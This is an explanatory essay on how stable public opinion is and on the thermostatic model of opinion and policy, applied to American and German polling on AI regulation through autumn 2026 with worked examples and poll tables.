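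To check whether the people who knew the parties' positions were just more attentive to the survey, the researchers compared each person's answers across issues. The same person was more likely to stay on one side of an issue if she knew where the parties stood on it. This knowledge mattered much more when she agreed with her own party. On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it also had unstable views. Using a different method from Converse, Freeder and colleagues concluded that about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, a range that includes the 30% implied by his figure.

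The finding can be read in two ways, and Freeder and colleagues don't try to choose between them. Some people care about an issue and learn which party agrees with them, while others pick a party and adopt its views. If most people do the latter, their opinions are stable but come from the parties, so politicians who follow those opinions are partly following their own parties' positions.

Politicians may not reason their way to consistent opinions either. Converse distinguished between how opinions line up at one moment and "dynamic" constraint, in which someone who changes her mind on one question has to adjust her answers to related ones. Coppock and Green (2022) found no dynamic constraint even in a sample of political elites. Their experiment suggests that elites may look consistent because people are more likely to criticise them when they aren't. An ordinary voter who wants both faster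 AI and stricter rules will rarely face such criticism.

Voters don't yet have much to learn about which AI policies go with which party. In the AP-NORC poll, neither party was clearly more trusted on AI. If Freeder and colleagues are right, opinions on AI rules should be less stable than opinions on taxes or health insurance, where the parties have disagreed for decades.

But even people who couldn't place the parties held fairly stable views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools. Political scientists call these "easy issues" because people can respond to them without much information. Whether a machine should decide who gets parole might be an easy issue too, though surely not whether a testing law should apply to models above a certain amount of computing power.

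### How a crowd can make sense when its members don't

Even if most people guess, the public as a whole may still give a sensible answer. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) found 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once since 1935. On 58% of them, the overall result never changed by as much as six percentage points, roughly the change needed to rule out chance. Opinion swung back and forth on only 18% of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to show such swings.

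Page and Shapiro explain this by cancellation. If one person moves from yes to no for no particular reason, someone else probably moves from no to yes, and the total stays about the same. The total therefore mostly reflects people's more lasting views.

Suppose that 30% of people are informed about a proposed AI law and favour it by 80% to 20%, while the other 70% guess and split evenly. Support for the law is then

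0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59, or 59%.

The guessers make the majority much smaller but don't change which side it is on, so a politician who followed the poll would still do what the informed people wanted.

This works only if the guessers' errors cancel. If the wording leads 65% of them to oppose the law, support is

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.24 + 0.245 = 0.485, or 48.5%.

The majority has flipped, though no informed person has changed her mind. A slightly smaller tilt would have been enough, since the law loses its majority once more than about 63% of the guessers oppose it. If 60% of people were informed, the law would keep its majority unless more than 95% of the guessers opposed it.

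Tilts in real surveys may often be smaller than this. In the conjoint experiment, people chose the first proposal shown 55.8% of the time. If 70% of those choices were guesses and the rest split evenly, about 58% of the guesses went to the first proposal. A tilt of that size against the law in the example would cut its support from 59% to about 53%, still a majority. But the order of two proposals is a weak influence compared with a phrase such as "let China win".

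Stable totals are weaker evidence of real opinions than they seem. Page and Shapiro point out that some questions get large majorities and others get even splits, whereas coin tossing would produce an even split every time. But a leading question can also produce a large majority, and pollsters who repeat its wording will probably get that majority again. Changes in the totals are better evidence. For example, fewer Americans favoured spending on the space programme during recessions, which makes sense for people with less money to spare, and a constant bias in the wording would not produce that change.

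Page and Shapiro also rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability that shows how a large crowd magnifies any small bias its members share. If 1,001 people judge independently, and each has a 52% chance of judging correctly whether a policy would serve her interests, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If each has a 48% chance, the majority will be right only about 10% of the time.

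People who get their information from the same misleading source will tend to make the same mistake, so their errors won't cancel. Page and Shapiro themselves thought this most likely in foreign affairs, where officials control much of the information and sometimes distort it. AI has a similar problem, because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about unreleased systems. If the companies all exaggerated how safe those systems were, or how close China was to matching them, polling more people would not correct the error.

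Cancellation can also fail if some groups know more than others. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, by Althaus, argues that uneven knowledge can give some people's opinions too much weight in surveys. Imagine two groups of equal size, office workers and drivers, facing a law that would speed up self-driving lorries. If everyone were fully informed, office workers would favour it by 80% to 20% and drivers would oppose it by the same margin, so the public would be evenly divided. But suppose that only half of the office workers and a tenth of the drivers are informed, and that everyone else guesses, splitting evenly. Support will be 65% among the office workers and 47% among the drivers, or 56% overall. Even with an unbiased question, the poll misses most of the drivers' opposition because most of them are guessing.

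### What this means for AI

German survey data allow a partial check on how firm opinions about AI rules are. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows between survey answers. An arrow from one answer to another means the first helps to predict the second, after allowing for the other answers with arrows to it. A computer worked out the arrows from the data, within limits the researchers set. The arrows don't prove that one opinion caused another.

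In the model, 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was high on both sides of politics, at 94% among left-wing voters and 88% among right-wing voters. Even among people who thought the EU's regulation was too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements. However, this was a yes-or-no question that didn't mention any costs.

Opinions about the EU's regulation itself look much less solid. According to the model, 77% of people had not heard of it. Yet 49% called its strictness appropriate, 32% said it was not strict enough, 11% said it was too strict, and only 8% said they didn't know. So at least 69% (77 − 8) must have judged a regulation they had never heard of. The paper doesn't say whether the interviewers described the regulation first. If they did, people may have been judging the description.

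The researchers also calculated how much each answer helps to predict the others. For an answer *Y* and a possible predictor *X*, they used the ratio

Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*).

The numerator measures how much the expected value of *Y* varies with *X*, and the denominator measures how much *Y* varies overall. The ratio is 0 if the average of *Y* is the same for every value of *X*, and 1 if *X* completely determines *Y*.

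For opinions on how strict the EU's regulation is, fear that AI will become uncontrollable scored 87.7%, while having heard of the regulation scored 0.1%. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared losing control of AI, 48% said the regulation was not strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed. Apparently, most people used the question about a particular regulation to express how worried they were about AI in general.

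That general worry seems fairly coherent. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 68% saw its development as an opportunity, compared with 15% of those who strongly disagreed. People who expected AI to spread false information were also more likely to fear losing control of it. This is constraint in Converse's sense, but it links people's feelings about AI rather than their positions on different rules. Cremaschi and colleagues had only a few policy questions, so they couldn't test whether people who want independent audits also want, say, a licensing system.

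About 40% of people with a very strong interest in AI had heard of the regulation, compared with 7% of those with no interest. If awareness of detailed AI proposals elsewhere is as uneven, polls on them could give extra weight to the views of enthusiasts, as the imaginary poll on lorries did to the views of office workers.

Most people probably have a settled preference for caution about AI but only weak opinions on specific policies. The German results fit this, and so does the conjoint experiment, in which only the preference for safety was clear from the start. If so, a poll that finds a large majority for caution is fairly good evidence of the direction people want. A poll that finds 60% support for a licensing agency is much weaker evidence, because a different description of the agency might produce 45%.

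This conclusion is uncertain, partly because the German survey is more than three years old and people have since had far more experience with AI. Each respondent also answered only once. None of the AI polls described so far reports how the same people answered the same policy question on two dates. Even the claim that the wish for caution is settled therefore rests on how widespread and coherent that wish is, rather than on direct evidence that individuals keep it.

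Researchers could test both parts of the claim by asking the same people every six months whether humans should keep control of AI, and whether they support specific rules such as licensing or independent testing. Using Converse's model, they could estimate the share with fixed opinions on a two-sided question by doubling the percentage who repeat their answer and subtracting 100%. If 90% gave the same answer twice on licensing, about 80% would have a fixed opinion, and a legislator could take a poll on licensing seriously. If only 65% gave the same answer twice, about 30% would have a fixed opinion. The researchers would need more than two rounds of interviews, because after two, someone like the nurse, who leans towards strict rules but has mixed feelings, would look like a guesser. They should also give a random half of the sample a different wording each time, to find out how many answers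 are stable only because the question was the same.

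## How does the thermostatic model of public opinion work?

People with weak opinions on particular rules can still notice, as a group, when the government starts doing much more or much less than before. The thermostatic model describes how their demand for policy changes in response. It models the public as a whole, so it doesn't require any one person to know the size of the defence budget. Researchers have tested it mainly on government spending, because budgets change every year by a known amount and American pollsters have asked the same questions about them since 1973.

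### The two equations

The model has three quantities. P is the actual level of policy, P* is the level the public prefers, and R is how much more policy the public wants than it has. Wlezien takes the public's preference to be that of the median person, who stands in the middle when everyone lines up from those who want least to those who want most. The first equation is

R = P* − P.

If P* is higher than P, the public asks for more. If P is higher, R is negative and the public asks for less. Researchers can rarely measure P*, so they study changes from one year to the next:

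ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP,

where Δ means "change in". Demand for more policy can therefore fall because the government has done more, or because people have come to want less. A poll that shows only the fall can't tell the two apart.

Soroka and Wlezien add what politicians do. They expect policymakers to increase policy when the public asks for more, and a simple way to write this is

ΔP = k × R,

where R is last year's demand and k is the share of the gap that the government closes in a year. If k is zero, politicians ignore the public. For k to be higher, according to *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, representatives have to perceive the public's preferences correctly, have incentives to act on them that outweigh their other incentives, and be able to act despite limits on money, information and legal power.

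Suppose the public always wants policy at 60 on some scale of strictness, and policy starts at 20. Demand for stricter policy then starts at 40, and what happens next depends on k.

| Government's response | Demand at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes a quarter of the gap each year (k = 0.25) | 40 | 30 | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| Moves one and a half times the gap (k = 1.5) | 40 | −20 | 10 | −5 |

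In the first case, policy rises by 10 in the first year and by 7.5 in the second, and after ten years demand has fallen to about 2. In the second case, policy jumps from 20 to 80, the public asks for less, and the government cuts it to 50, which is too low. The public has wanted 60 throughout, but a newspaper that reported only the polls would say the public had demanded strict rules, turned against them, and then wanted them back.

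Each year's demand is (1 − k) times the previous year's. Demand shrinks smoothly if k is below 1 and swings back and forth, by less each time, if k is between 1 and 2. If k is above 2, each swing would be larger than the last.

All of this assumes that people see everything the government does. If they notice only half of it, they compare the 60 they want with half of P, so they keep asking for more until policy reaches 120, twice what they want. A government that followed the polls would stop at 120, and the polls would show a satisfied public. If people noticed nothing, they would keep asking for more no matter how much the government did.

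### What Wlezien found in American budgets

Wlezien used a question from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, on whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on a given purpose. He followed the answers for defence and for five kinds of social programme. For each, he calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". If 40% say too little and 20% say too much, net support is 20 points.

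Wlezien then compared yearly changes in net support between 1977 and 1991 with inflation-adjusted changes in appropriations, the sums that Congress authorises. A fair test also has to allow for changes in P*, since people might want more defence because the world has become more dangerous. Nobody had measured P* for defence, so he used a stand-in, the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it. For social programmes he used people's expectations for the economy, because Americans tend to favour more social spending when they are optimistic.

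| Appropriations that rise by 1% | Change in net support for more of that spending |
|---|---|
| Defence | −2.70 points |
| All five social programmes together | −0.18 points, on average, for each programme |
| Welfare alone | −0.14 points |
| Health alone | −0.06 points, not reliable |
| Education alone | −0.04 points, not reliable |
| Big cities alone | −0.01 points, not reliable |
| Environment alone | −0.01 points, not reliable |

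A 5% rise in the defence budget would therefore leave net support for more defence spending 13.5 points lower than it would otherwise be. When Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years with the largest increases, a 1% rise still lowered net support by 2.46 points. There are only fifteen yearly observations, but the effect is about six times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

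The public's response to social spending was fifteen times weaker, and was mostly to the total. When Congress raised spending on schools, support for spending more on them didn't reliably fall, but it did fall slightly when total social spending rose. Welfare was the only programme whose own budget reliably affected support, and even there, support responded more to total social spending (−0.21) than to the welfare budget.

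Wlezien's explanation is that people had heard Reagan was cutting "social programs" but not what was happening to each one. If so, demand for education spending could rise in a year when the education budget grew, because Congress had cut another social program. An education secretary would then be wrong to treat the poll as the public's judgment of her budget.

Defence is easier to follow because it has one large budget that the news covers every year. People at all levels of education responded to defence spending, while better-educated people responded more than others to social spending. For crime, foreign aid and space exploration, Wlezien found no reliable response. This suggests that a government can't assume the public will tell it when to stop on a subject the news rarely covers. Demand for more foreign aid, for example, could stay the same whether the budget doubled or halved.

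The public's preferred level of spending also rose every year. With no change in the defence budget or in feelings about the Soviet Union, net support for more defence spending would have risen by about 11.5 points a year. Defence appropriations had to grow by 4.3% a year (11.53 ÷ 2.70) to keep demand for more spending steady, and appropriations for social programmes by about 8%. So if demand doesn't fall after a government acts, the public's preferred level of policy may be rising about as fast as policy itself.

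People responded to appropriations rather than to the money that agencies later spent, so they can't have learned about the changes mainly from new bases or clinics in their towns. Soroka and Wlezien later looked for the source of this information in the news, and described the results in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). They collected coverage since 1980 from 17 newspapers and six television stations and picked out every sentence about spending going up or down, tens of thousands for each fiscal year. For each year, they subtracted the number of "down" sentences from the number of "up" sentences.

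For defence, welfare and health, this count followed the real budgets fairly well, and public preferences followed the count. It didn't work for education and the environment. The public often seemed to adjust to several years of coverage added together, rather than reacting quickly to each year's change as Soroka and Wlezien had expected. A poll taken a month after a new law may therefore show little reaction even if one comes later.

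Wlezien's 1995 paper tested only the first equation. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien tested both in nineteen policy areas across the United States, Britain and Canada, the only countries with long enough records of both opinion and spending. They found that the public adjusted to policy and that policymakers adjusted to the public, though both responses varied with the importance of the issue and the design of the government.

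Policymakers clearly respond only partly to public opinion. Americans' preferences became more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s. If politicians had followed opinion closely, policy would have caught up and each shift would have stopped much sooner. How often policy matches opinion on particular issues is a separate question.

### Do people follow policy, or just the party in power?

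Most voters pay little attention to politics, so it is odd that they would react to appropriations. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues propose a simpler explanation. People know roughly that Democrats want the government to do more and Republicans want it to do less, and they know who is president. From those two facts they infer which way policy is moving, and they are usually right.

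One example is Barack Obama's health care law. It required people to buy private insurance, an idea from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and it resembled a plan that the Republican Mitt Romney had introduced in Massachusetts. The public still saw it as decidedly liberal because a Democratic president had proposed it and Democrats had passed it.

To show how this could produce thermostatic opinion, Coggins and colleagues imagine voters spread along a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, with those further left wanting more government. Democrats set policy at 30 when in power, and Republicans set it at 70. A third of voters are to the left of 30, a third between the parties, and a third to the right of 70. Every voter has to say whether the government should do more or less.

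Under a Democratic president, only the voters on the left, 33.3% of the total, want more government. When a Republican takes over, policy moves to 70, which is on the other side of the middle group. The left still wants more government and the right still wants less, but the middle group now wants more too. Support for more government doubles to 66.7%, though nobody has changed their mind about how much government they want. If policy moves gradually and people can answer "about right", support swings slowly instead of jumping, which looks more like real polling.

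Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues later developed the idea in a book, *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, which calls it the "implied" thermostatic model and divides issues into three types. On partisan issues, such as taxes and the welfare state, the parties disagree year after year, and opinion moves away from whichever party holds the White House. On non-partisan issues, such as national parks, voters can't infer anything from the president's party. The third type is cultural change, where opinion moves in one direction for decades.

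Support for equal rights for Black Americans, women and gay people belongs to this third type. According to Coggins and colleagues, it rose by roughly four to seven points per decade, whoever was president, partly because younger generations replaced older ones and partly because people of all ages changed their minds. In the model's terms, P* was moving, so policy could become much more egalitarian without the public wanting the change to stop.

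To test the theory, Coggins and colleagues used polls going back as far as the late 1940s to measure how liberal the public was on each issue every year. They calculated the yearly change and reversed its sign when a Republican was president. A negative average means opinion tended to move away from the president's party.

| Type of issue | Series with a negative average | Statistically significant and negative |
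|---|---|---|
| Strongly partisan (21 series) | 20 | About half |
| Less partisan (10 series) | 4 | None |
| Equal rights (3 series) | 1 | None |

Opinion on regulating business, one of the partisan issues, moved away from the president's party by about 0.41 points a year, or a little over three points in an eight-year presidency. On science and technology, which the researchers classed as less partisan, the average was +1.524, so opinion tended to move towards the president's party. This is not a thermostatic pattern, but the result is only on the edge of statistical significance, and it is hard to say what "towards" means on an issue where the parties usually agree.

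The 20 out of 21 result is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the series overlap. For example, "taxation" and "inflation" both fall under "macroeconomics", and "abortion" falls under "privacy". The researchers also sorted the issues into types themselves, and admit their judgements were partly subjective.

A bigger problem is that presidents do tend to move policy in their party's direction. If voters followed policy closely but didn't know who was president, opinion on partisan issues would still move away from the president's party, so the result fits both explanations.

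The ten less partisan series don't rule out a response to policy either. If presidents of both parties increased spending on space in some years and cut it in others, and the public reacted every time, a test based only on the president's party would miss it. Wlezien's finding on space is more informative, because he compared opinion with actual appropriations and still found no reliable response.

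Soroka and Wlezien's book explains the variation between issues differently. They expect people to respond "only in domains of some public importance". Coggins and colleagues reply that crime and Social Security are important to the public, yet opinion on them doesn't move against the president's party, because the parties' positions are too similar. They concede that importance and party conflict usually go together, since parties fight over things that voters care about. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, but they lead to different predictions for an issue that people find important but that has no clear party line. AI was roughly such an issue in autumn 2026.

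Some evidence does separate the effect of policy from the effect of the president's party. In the Niskanen Center interview, Soroka said that after George W. Bush cut taxes in the early 2000s, fewer Americans thought their taxes were too high. The drop was largest among richer people, who had gained most from the cuts. Everyone knew that a Republican was president, so the party cue alone doesn't explain why richer people reacted more. But they may have reacted more because they follow politics more closely.

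In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) tested the two explanations in the same statistical model. They used American polls and budgets from 1976 to 2019 for education, the environment, health and welfare, and allowed for the size of the economy. An extra $100 billion of social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support for more spending by about 2.4 points. Adding the president's party to the model reduced this effect only slightly, to 2.1 points. If people had been reacting only to the president's party, the effect should have disappeared.

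With the same budget and economy, net support for more social spending was about 3.1 points lower under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. That difference is as large as the effect of an extra $146 billion of spending (3.069 ÷ 21.05, in trillions). Wlezien found no effect of the president's party in 1995, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues infer that party cues have become more important since then. They also note that people may be reacting to presidential actions that budgets don't record, such as executive orders.

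As in 1995, people responded to social spending as a whole rather than to each programme's budget. Education was again the exception, as people did not respond reliably to spending on it or to the president's party. Both explanations therefore seem partly right for American social spending. The study can't show how people react to regulation, because regulation has no budget line that rises or falls each year.

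### Why a changing answer can be useful

A fickle public would change its answers for no reason connected with policy. A thermostatic public changes them in a predictable direction, which makes the changes informative. Rearranging the first equation gives

ΔP* = ΔR + ΔP.

If a government knows how much policy and demand have each changed, it can work out whether the public's preferred level of regulation has changed too. Suppose it tightens the rules by 10 points on the scale used earlier. If demand for stricter rules falls by 10, people still want the same level of regulation, and the government has moved policy closer to it. If demand falls by 25, their preferred level has dropped by 15, and politicians have a reason to reconsider.

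If demand doesn't change at all, people's preferred level may have risen by 10, or they may not have noticed the new rules. The correct response is more policy in the first case and better publicity in the second. Pollsters could help tell which it is by asking people whether they have heard of the rules.

Polls and policy aren't measured on the same scale, so nobody can do this subtraction exactly after a single law. But with a long enough record, researchers can estimate how much opinion shifts when policy changes. Wlezien, for example, found that a 1% increase in defence spending corresponded to a 2.70-point change in net support.

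Changes in public opinion are more informative than its levels. Americans are much more willing to spend more on "the poor" than on "welfare", so either question alone gives a misleading idea of how much they want to spend. But Soroka says in the Niskanen Center interview that answers to the two questions rise and fall almost perfectly in parallel. A politician can therefore learn from either one whether demand for spending is growing, but not exactly how much spending would satisfy it.

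The model also explains why governments often feel voters are ungrateful. Democrats usually move policy to the left of the median voter and Republicans to the right, and the longer a party governs, the further it goes. A president can keep every campaign promise and still go further than the average voter wants, because candidates don't write their promises only for that voter. Some of the people who wanted more are satisfied and stop asking, while others begin to think policy has gone too far. Wlezien suggests this is one reason Americans often replace the president's party after two terms.

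### When the signal fails

A government can rely on the public's reaction only if people can see what it is doing. Dividing power between national and regional governments makes policy harder to see, and Soroka (2017) considers federalism especially important in determining how clear the signals about policy are. If Congress loosens a rule while three large states tighten theirs, even an attentive voter may not know whether policy has become stricter overall.

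News coverage can also make people react too early. Soroka and Wlezien found that some coverage of spending was about what the government might do the following year. If the public hears a lot about a bill that never passes, demand for action could fall even though policy hasn't changed.

When people can't see a policy, they may judge it by its results. Wlezien's *On Policy Responsiveness* gives pollution as a possible case, because people notice dirty air more easily than emission limits. This could work well for harms that are common and visible. But Wlezien adds that the results of most government regulation are hard to detect, and that people often can't tell who is responsible for them. Judging by results can even reverse the public's signal to government. After a serious accident, people may demand stricter rules even though the government has just tightened them, and after several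 years without one, they may see no need for the rules that prevented accidents.

The model also requires a single scale on which everyone can agree that policy has gone up or down. Spending has one, but regulation often doesn't. A legislature might introduce strict rules on chatbots for children and repeal a testing requirement for powerful models in the same week. Voters could reasonably disagree about whether regulation had increased or decreased. Even if the public's demand for "more regulation" then fell, legislators wouldn't know which change had satisfied people.

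The budget studies suggest that this kind of confusion is common. Americans treated different social programmes almost as substitutes, so more money for one could reduce demand for another. Wlezien found that when fear of the Soviet Union raised demand for defence spending by 10 points, net support for social spending fell by about one point, even though the social programmes themselves had not changed.

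Finally, people have to react in time. In the earlier example, the public wants policy at 60 when it stands at 20. Suppose people now react to last year's policy instead of this year's. A government that tries to close the whole gap at once moves policy to 60 in the first year. But people are still reacting to the old level of 20, so they ask for 40 more, and the government raises policy to 100. By the time they object, policy has been too high for two years. It then falls to 60 and then to 20, and the cycle repeats every six years.

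The same government would have reached 60 in one year and stayed there if there had been no delay. Given the delay, it would do better to close only a quarter of the apparent gap each year. Policy would then rise from 20 to 30, 40, 47.5 and 52.5, and approach 60 without going past it.

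## Does opinion on AI regulation behave like a thermostat?

The thermostatic model predicts that demand for AI regulation will rise while the government looks hands-off and fall once it brings in rules that people can see. If people can't tell which way policy is going, a change in policy shouldn't affect demand. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress had passed no broad AI law by December 2026. American polls can therefore provide at least a rough test of whether demand rises while the government looks hands-off. Testing whether demand falls after visible rules are introduced requires evidence from places with stricter rules.

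### Has demand for regulation risen?

Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If each poll interviewed about 1,000 people, a change of more than about four points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

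Other pollsters have also repeated questions. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked twice whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, asked likely voters whether the government needs to regulate AI or should let the free market decide, and published the latest result in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

The longest series comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks whether the government should regulate each of about 40 industries more or less. YouGov (2024) reported that the share wanting more regulation of AI had risen 15 points since February 2023. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) puts the share after that rise at 72%. YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025) reports a third result.

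| Pollster and answer | Earlier poll | Later poll | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: regulate AI more | 57%, February 2023 | 72%, September 2024 (about ±4) | +15 |
| YouGov: regulate AI more | 72%, September 2024 (about ±4) | 71%, August 2025 (about ±6) | −1 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: government not doing enough | 69%, April 2025 (±2.5) | 74%, March 2026 (±3.3) | +5 |
| Navigator Research: more regulation | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | +6 |
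| Rasmussen Reports: government needs to regulate | 61%, March 2026 | 64%, September 2026 (±3) | +3 |

The YouGov margins are wider than the published ones because only about half of each sample answered the question about AI.

A change between two polls is less certain than either result alone. The margins of error in Quinnipiac's two polls combine to about 4.1 points (√(2.5² + 3.3²)), so its five-point rise only just exceeds the combined margin. Rasmussen's three-point rise could easily be due to chance. Part of Quinnipiac's increase also came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 16% to 13%, while the share who thought the government was doing enough fell only from 15% to 13%. Still, none of the series shows a clear fall, and pollsters on both the left and the right found increases in 2026.

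The timing fits the model less well. The largest rise happened while Biden was president, and his executive order, if it had any effect, made policy stricter. If the public noticed the order and hadn't changed its mind about AI, its demand for more regulation should have fallen. By the equation ΔP* = ΔR + ΔP, if demand rises while policy becomes stricter, the level of regulation people want must rise by more than demand does.

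YouGov also asked about other industries, which helps check whether Americans had become keener on regulation in general. If they had, support for regulating most industries would have risen. It changed little for most of them, although it rose by eight points for groceries and fell by 11 for professional sports. Support can shift like this for no obvious reason, but the 15-point change for AI was larger than for any other industry. Something about AI in particular seems to have changed people's minds. ChatGPT was about three months old in February 2023, so many people may not have formed a view by then.

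Then Trump took office and revoked the order, and YouGov's figure stayed almost the same. If the equation holds, people's preferred level of regulation fell by about as much as policy loosened, which would be a coincidence. Most people probably didn't notice the change. Demand for regulation may also have risen without YouGov detecting it, because the combined margin of error for those two polls is about seven points.

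### Other reasons for the rise

Demand could also have grown because of more capable models, reported incidents, fears about jobs, data centres, or AI company leaders' warnings about their own products. Any of these would raise P*, the level of regulation the public wants. A new law would still reduce demand, but satisfying people would take more regulation than before. If concern kept growing, as Americans' appetite for defence spending did, demand might not fall even if the government passed an AI law every year.

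Job fears fit the timing best. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of April 2025, 56% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. By March 2026, 70% did, and the share of workers worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete had risen from 21% to 30%. For job fears to explain the whole five-point rise in Quinnipiac's regulation series, people who expect losses would have to be 36 points more likely than others to say the government is doing too little (0.14 × 0.36 ≈ 0.05), which is a large but possible difference.

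Pollsters could use data they already have to check whether job fears are behind the demand for regulation. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, while the share among all adults rose from 73% to 79%. If job fears are behind the demand, it should have risen most among adults under 30.

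General dislike of AI is a weaker explanation for the growing support for regulation. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Support for regulation in YouGov's polling rose by about 14 points between 2023 and 2025, while attitudes to AI were improving. In Navigator Research's October survey, 62% of frequent AI users and 57% of people who love the technology also wanted more regulation. Some of them probably want regulation to make a technology they like safer.

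More capable models are surely part of the background, but people seem to have noticed the improvement only gradually. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who thought so about medical advice fell by five. In 2026, Americans still thought AI did worse than people on every task covered in both years.

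September 2026 offers a test of whether warnings change public opinion, because several AI leaders called for a slowdown that month and there was much discussion of rogue AI agents. Opinion about AI itself barely changed. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was two points lower than in March. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), opinion even improved, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October.

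But the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, according to Navigator Research. Inflation was still far ahead, at 61%. The rise began before the September warnings, so they can't be the only cause. If AI keeps becoming more salient, a thermostatic response will become more likely.

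People who object to data centres often want something other than AI regulation. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 72% of those who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% gave water use and 41% gave noise. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs more regulation while thinking of her electricity bill might be satisfied by a law on power prices that did not regulate AI models.

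### Do voters know which way policy is going?

The model also applies only if people notice what the government is doing, either directly or by inferring it from the party in power. In September 2026, 55% of likely voters thought that Trump put innovation ahead of safety in AI, 13% thought the reverse and 32% weren't sure, according to *Trump and AI*. Among Republicans, 28% thought he put safety first. So a little over half of voters could have inferred that policy was becoming looser, which might produce a weak thermostatic response but probably not a strong one.

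People are about as unsure of Trump's views on regulation in general. In August 2025, YouGov found that 45% of Americans thought he wanted less government regulation and 28% thought he wanted more, but 82% knew that he wanted higher tariffs. Individual decisions on AI attract even less notice. Some weeks before Navigator Research published its October survey, Trump held a summit where he argued that AI companies should "self-regulate" and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Navigator reports that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

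A party cue, meaning a known and steady difference between the parties, could make up for this inattention. YouGov's 2025 survey can be used to compare AI with industries the parties have fought over for decades. The table combines respondents who wanted "much more" and "somewhat more" regulation.

| Industry | Democrats who want more regulation | Republicans who want more regulation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
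| Firearms | 87% | 30% | 57 points |
| Oil and gas | 70% | 31% | 39 points |
| Cryptocurrency | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| Artificial intelligence | 76% | 67% | 9 points |
| Social media | 66% | 60% | 6 points |

Only about 150 people from each party answered the question about AI, so even the nine-point gap could be due to chance. In October 2026 Navigator Research found a gap of 13 points, with 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanting more regulation. The two pollsters word their questions differently, so the larger number isn't good evidence that the gap has grown.

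The parties differ more about AI's pace. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC (2026) that AI was developing too fast. The margins of error are 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the 22-point gap could be as small as 16 points or as large as 28, and the Republican figure could be slightly below half. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats and Republicans may therefore want much the same things from AI policy but disagree about how things are going under Trump.

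Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in the government to regulate AI changed with the presidency. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares responses from 2024, under Biden, with responses from February 2026, under Trump. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the total rose only from 62% to 67%.

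The question measures confidence in the government, and a person can want strict rules while doubting that this government will write them well. Still, the answers show that people in both parties take the president's party into account when answering questions about AI policy. Similarly, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that in a March 2025 survey, more Democrats trusted the European Union than the United States to regulate AI (54% to 36%), while more Republicans trusted the United States (54% to 33%).

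Trump doesn't explain all of the Democrats' worry about AI. The share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president, and reached 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell by nine points after 2023, to 50%. Party cues could help explain the changes after Trump returned to office, but not the earlier, larger increase among Democrats.

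### Which party do people trust on AI?

Polls in autumn 2026 gave conflicting results on which party would handle AI better. The results should have been roughly consistent if voters had learned a clear difference between the parties.

On 15 September, Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that Republicans had a small lead, within the margin of error, in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports described a significant Democratic advantage. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, also showed the Democrats well ahead.

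| Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
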